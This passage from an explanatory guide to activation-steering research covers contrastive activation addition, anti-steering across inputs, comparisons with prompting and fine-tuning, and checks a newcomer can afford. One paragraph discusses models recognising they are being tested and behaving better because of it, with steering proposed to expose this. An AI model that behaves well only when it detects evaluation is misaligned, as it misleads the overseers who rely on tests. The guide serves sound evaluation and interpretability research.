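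Another reader doubted that contrastive vectors are expressed in the model's own concepts. That description seemed to fit steering with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break activations down into many simpler features. Panickssery replied "Perhaps", but thought that CAA vectors might come closer to the model's natural concepts than fine-tuning on the same prompts would, because a single vector leaves much less room to fit accidental details. She added that she should check for new research.

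A further reply compared a steering vector to a "weirdly-constructed LoRA with rank 1". LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. In the simplest case, rank 1, the addition consists of two vectors, a and b. When an activation x comes in, the model multiplies b with x to get a single number, and adds a times that number:

x → x + a(b · x)

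Steering adds the same vector for every x, while the rank-1 LoRA adds (b · x)a, which depends on x. But language models tend to have a few directions in which the activations are very large and nearly constant. If b points along one of these and has the right length, b · x stays close to 1 and the LoRA adds almost exactly a every time. A rank-1 LoRA can therefore imitate a steering vector, and someone who knows the constant direction can construct that LoRA without any training.

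The comparison weakens the idea that steering and fine-tuning are fundamentally different, and so does later work. *Trained steering vectors may work as activation oracles* describes an attempt to teach the open model Qwen3-8B to answer questions about activations. The experimenter replaced a LoRA of about 175 million parameters with two trained steering vectors per layer, about 295,000 parameters in total, and got surprisingly good results. CAA differs in that it finds its vector by averaging instead of training. Panickssery left open whether averaging finds something closer to the model's own concepts.

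### Choosing a question

These doubts apply most to the project a newcomer is likely to think of first, which is to choose a bad trait, build a vector, show that the trait declines, and offer the result as a safety measure. The researcher then has to explain why a developer wouldn't simply train the trait away, a question that doesn't arise when steering is used to test an explanation. Ball's jailbreak study, for example, tested whether subtracting one jailbreak's vector would stop other jailbreaks from working, and the answer would matter even if no company ever used the vectors as a defence.

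Steering can also help with evaluations. Panickssery and colleagues proposed using it to search for hidden faults. If a small change to a model's activations easily triggers a bad behaviour, an unusual prompt might trigger it too, and if no small change does, that is some reassurance. Steering may also help when models recognise that they are being tested. According to *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 forum post, this recognition complicated Apollo Research's evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and contrastive steering has a reputation for reducing it. If a model behaves worse after steering reduces this recognition, its earlier good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. As its title indicates, the post suggests that the method may not work for much longer.

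A newcomer can also start with steering and then look for a research finding in other work. The blog post *Why I'm Doing This* describes someone who set out to learn interpretability by trying to replicate Anthropic's findings on open models. Early on, they steered a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to check that their code worked.

Persona vectors, which represent a character or role that a model can adopt, provide a current example of steering as a research tool. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) revisits the problem in the January application of whether reducing sycophancy has to make a model worse when the user is right. The researchers took existing vectors for a range of roles. Each was the difference between a model's activations when playing the role and when acting as its usual assistant self, so none came from sycophancy data. If the roles' labels predicted behaviour, steering towards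 critical roles should reduce sycophancy, and steering towards conformist ones should increase it.

They tested this on one Gemma and one Qwen model, and compared each role vector with ten random vectors of the same strength. Roles marked by doubt or scrutiny achieved much of CAA's reduction in sycophancy. Unlike CAA, they preserved accuracy when the user was correct, according to the abstract of *Playing Devil's Advocate*. This suggests that a model can become less sycophantic without becoming contrarian, and that CAA's loss of accuracy comes from its particular vector. The researchers present role vectors as an alternative to CAA for reducing sycophancy. Panickssery's question about training applies to that proposal but not to the comparison of vectors, which a newcomer could repeat with other traits on a small open model.

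## How far steering results can be trusted

Papers on steering usually report a vector's average effect, which can hide failures on individual prompts. Suppose a vector meant to increase sycophancy raises a model's preference for the sycophantic answer by 0.5 on six prompts and lowers it by 0.3 on four others. The average change is (6 × 0.5 − 4 × 0.3) / 10 = +0.18, which looks like a modest success, but on 40% of the prompts the vector had the opposite of its intended effect, which is called anti-steering.

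### Anti-steering, input by input

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, were the first to measure how much CAA's effect varies between inputs. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen1.5 14B Chat on 40 datasets covering subjects such as political views, personality and attitudes to shutdown. For each question, they calculated the model's raw score (logit) for the answer showing the behaviour minus its score for the opposite answer. They repeated this at seven multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the differences. If the line slopes downwards, the vector anti-steers that question, meaning it pushes the model away from the intended behaviour.

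For every behaviour, the slopes varied widely between questions, and some were negative. Corrigibility did well, with most questions in a single cluster. Myopic reward had looked like a clear success in the original CAA averages, but its typical slope was low and its questions split into two clusters. In several datasets, the vector pushed the model away from the intended behaviour on almost half of the questions.

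Later work sometimes treats this as a general rate. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) cites Tan's group for anti-steering on 30–50% of inputs, but the original "almost 50%" referred to several datasets. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) gives a better overall figure for anti-steering, about a third of inputs across 36 datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat, with a range of 3% to 50% by dataset.

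These rates count a tiny shift in the wrong direction the same as a large one, and neither shift necessarily changes the model's answer. A rate of 50% could come from a vector that has almost no effect or from one that has large effects in both directions.

Some of the variation comes from the answer format. Tan and colleagues balanced A and B, and "Yes" and "No", across their contrast pairs, but the vectors often still worked better when the behaviour had one particular label. That label was B for one corrigibility dataset and A for a dataset on self-awareness.

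The researchers also tested whether vectors still work when the prompt changes. They built a vector under an ordinary system prompt, then added an instruction such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." Behaviours that were easy to steer under the first prompt usually stayed easy under the second, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. But steering was weaker on average under the new prompts. It also tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both, which is a drawback because people mostly want to steer a model towards things it doesn't already do.

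### What predicts failure

Braun and colleagues looked for signs in the contrast pairs that steering might work poorly. They found that steering worked better when the activation differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer formed separate groups along the steering vector. They measured this separation as the distance between the two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread within a group.

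*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis on the same experiments, compares the six easiest datasets with the six hardest. Depending on how Braun wrote the contrast pairs, vectors anti-steered 9.5% to 22.5% of inputs in the easiest group and around half in the hardest.

The thesis also measures how much the individual differences disagree by dividing their average length by the length of the steering vector. The ratio is 1 if all the differences are the same, and it rises if they point in different directions, because they partly cancel when averaged. For example, (2, 0) and (0, 2) each have length 2, but their average, (1, 1), has length 1.41, so the ratio is 2 / 1.41, or 1.41. Braun found ratios near 2 for the most steerable behaviours and above 4 for the least steerable.

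Because the differences had similar lengths here, their average cosine similarity to the steering vector is about 1 divided by this ratio. That is only about 0.5 even for the best behaviours, and below 0.25 for the worst. This supports Braun's explanation that some behaviours don't correspond to a single direction, although the evidence comes from one model and multiple-choice questions.

Braun's results show that averaging more pairs makes a steering vector stable without making it reliable. With 5 to 30 pairs, vectors for the same behaviour varied widely from sample to sample. With 150, most had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to a vector built from 500. But the experiments that found anti-steering on a third of inputs already used 250 pairs.

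Better-written pairs didn't help much either. Braun and colleagues compared seven formats, some with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, some with five worked examples, and some with both. The instructions and examples made the activation differences much more similar across pairs, but no format clearly steered better, and the anti-steering rate stayed between 29% and 43%. Perhaps this similarity came from the shared instruction rather than the behaviour. They did not test discarding the pairs whose differences were unlike the rest.

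Azizi and colleagues tested a correction to the steering vector. They estimated which directions in activation space the model's output is most sensitive to, and removed the vector's components along the top 15. These components made up only 1–5% of the vector's squared length, but steering with them alone shifted the output opposite to the intended direction on 53% to 100% of inputs. The corrected vector beat ordinary CAA in all 25 open-ended comparisons, across three models and three tasks. Finding the sensitive directions took about 40 seconds per layer on one GPU.

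However, they built each CAA vector from only 20 pairs, few enough that Braun's group found vectors unstable. Some of the improvement may come from repairing a poor vector. A comparison using 150 or more pairs would show how much of the improvement remains.

### Prompting and fine-tuning

A steering vector can work reliably and still be a worse choice than a prompt. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Another language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. The table averages the results over two layers per model.

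| Method | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT: training a small edit to the activations | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1: a trained steering vector | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means, the calculation behind CAA | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The difference-in-means vectors were much better at detecting concepts than at steering. They did slightly better than asking a language model at telling texts that contained a concept from texts that didn't. A newcomer's vector may therefore be a good detector even if it steers badly.

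AxBench is a harsh test of CAA for two reasons. Its concepts are mostly topics and kinds of wording, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than traits like sycophancy. Its positive and negative examples also answered different instructions, so subtracting their activations left in differences that matched contrast pairs would have removed. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) separately challenged AxBench's assessment of sparse autoencoders. They brought the autoencoders close to LoRA's score by choosing features with labelled examples, but this doesn't strengthen the case for CAA.

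*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) fixed the pairing problem by using 72 pairs of responses per concept, with both responses in each pair answering the same instruction. It compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma models and measured side effects on language quality, knowledge, mathematics and safety. No activation method beat prompting at eliciting the concepts without causing more side effects overall. Increasing the steering strength generally increased both the intended effects and the side effects. The intended effect often remained when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, but the side effects tended to get worse.

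Newer methods have narrowed the gap. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) treats a prompt as a kind of steering whose strength varies from token to token, and describes how to train steering to imitate this. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, A-PSR, which also varies its strength by token, raised the 9B model's concept rating by 1.30 points out of 2. Its side effects averaged 0.12 on their normalised scale.

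*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) reports that another new method beat every other activation method in all 12 settings tested. Prompting still won on AxBench, but the new method beat prompting on truthfulness, personality and emotion in all three models. This suggests steering may compete better with prompting on traits than on topics, which fits CAA's mixed results against simple prompts. The 2024 forum post *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* cautions that researchers mostly test new steering methods on datasets made for those methods, where they do well.

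### A held-out test of CAA

Raj asked how strongly a model can be steered before it loses too much ability. Raj steered the seven CAA behaviours up and down in four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, giving 56 combinations. Raj chose each layer by its effect on behaviour, then looked for the multiplier that changed behaviour most while keeping losses within a limit on three benchmarks (MMLU, a set of science questions, and a test of everyday reasoning). Raj then fixed the settings and tested them on new questions.

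The effects on behaviour carried over well to the new questions, with a rank correlation of 0.945 between the two sets. Preserving the models' abilities was harder. With a limit of one percentage point on the loss of ability, Raj found no acceptable multiplier in 32 of the 56 combinations. Of the other 24, 23 kept their effect on the new questions, but only 9 also stayed within the limit. With a limit of three points, 40 of 55 met both conditions, and with five points, 43 of 56 did.

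The one-point result may exaggerate the damage, because Raj required the lower end of a confidence interval to stay within the limit. If steering switched 5% of 1,500 answers between correct and incorrect, equally in each direction, the margin of error would be about one point, so a harmless vector could easily fail.

Raj also checked whether any disturbance of similar size would have the same effect. For each of the 109 distinct settings, Raj compared the CAA vector with 20 control vectors of each type below. CAA's average gain was 0.124 on a probability scale from 0 to 1.

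| Control | What it has in common with CAA | Average gain | Settings where CAA beat nearly all controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vector | Length | 0.001 | 105 of 109 |
| Shuffled labels | Examples, method and length | 0.001 | 79 of 109 |
| Rescaled random vector | Amount of change on unrelated prompts | 0.003 | 92 of 109 |

Raj made the shuffled vectors by swapping the positive and negative answers in about half of the pairs, chosen at random. The swaps rarely balance exactly, so a shuffled vector can still point partly along the real one or against it. In 30 settings, at least one of the 20 shuffled vectors did as well as the real one. The shuffled vectors average near zero, which hides this, so a newcomer should make several and look at the spread.

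For the last control, Raj adjusted random vectors until they changed the model's next-token probabilities about as much as CAA did on questions about the other six behaviours. This rules out the explanation that CAA vectors work only because they disrupt the model more. But the gains are averages over questions, so none of the controls rules out anti-steering.

Further tests at the three-point limit found damage that the chosen benchmarks had not detected. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 10 points on average, although the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases, with only 64 problems tested. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%.

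Open-ended answers were a harder test. Raj had GPT-5.6 Sol rate answers from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour, without knowing which model or steering had produced them:

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy was the only behaviour that steering changed as intended in both directions. Subtracting the hallucination vector made the models hallucinate more, even though steering had passed the multiple-choice test. Raj used only 24 prompts per behaviour and didn't check the ratings against human judgments, but the original CAA experiments also found that steering hardly changed refusal in open-ended text.

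### Are larger models harder to steer?

There is little direct evidence that larger models are harder to steer. Tan and colleagues found that much the same behaviours were easy or hard to steer in four models ranging from 2 to 70 billion parameters. This finding is only about which behaviours are easier to steer than others, so the larger models could still have responded less overall. In AxBench, steering with difference in means scored 0.24 at both model sizes, while prompting scored about 50% higher in the larger model than in the smaller one.

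Factors other than model size also matter. Raj's four models are nearly the same size, yet CAA's average gain was about twice as large in Llama 2 and Mistral as in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5.

A model might also start an answer under the influence of a vector and then correct itself. Multiple-choice tests score a single token, so they can't detect this, and AxBench only scored responses of up to 128 tokens. A better test would steer models of several sizes from one family while they write long answers. It should set the vector's norm relative to that of the residual stream, as Raj did when comparing models, because the same multiplier can steer one model strongly and another weakly.

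### Checks a newcomer can afford

Before any steering, a newcomer can do a first check by dividing the average length of the pair differences by the length of the computed vector. If the ratio is above 4, another behaviour is probably a better choice, though a low ratio doesn't guarantee that steering will work.

The other checks take about half an hour of GPU time on a 7-billion-parameter model, at the speeds assumed earlier for the sycophancy project. That roughly doubles the project's total GPU time.

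| Check | Extra GPU-minutes | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Plot the shift for each test question, marked by answer letter | 0 | Anti-steering behind a good average, or a vector that only works for one letter |
| Try 20 shuffled vectors on 50 questions | 3 | An effect that vectors without the right labels can also produce |
| Write a serious prompt for the same behaviour and test it on the same questions | 4 | A vector that adds nothing to plain instructions |
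| Read the open-ended answers at each strength | 0, already in the project | An effect limited to multiple choice, or broken text |
| Run 500 MMLU questions and 64 mathematics problems, with and without steering | 20 | Lost knowledge or reasoning |
| Fix all settings, then test 100 new questions, half with a different system prompt | 1 | Settings that only suit the questions or prompt used to choose them |

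Small tests have wide margins of error. If a vector anti-steers 20 of 50 questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 54%. A test with 64 mathematics problems can detect only a large loss, of roughly ten points or more.
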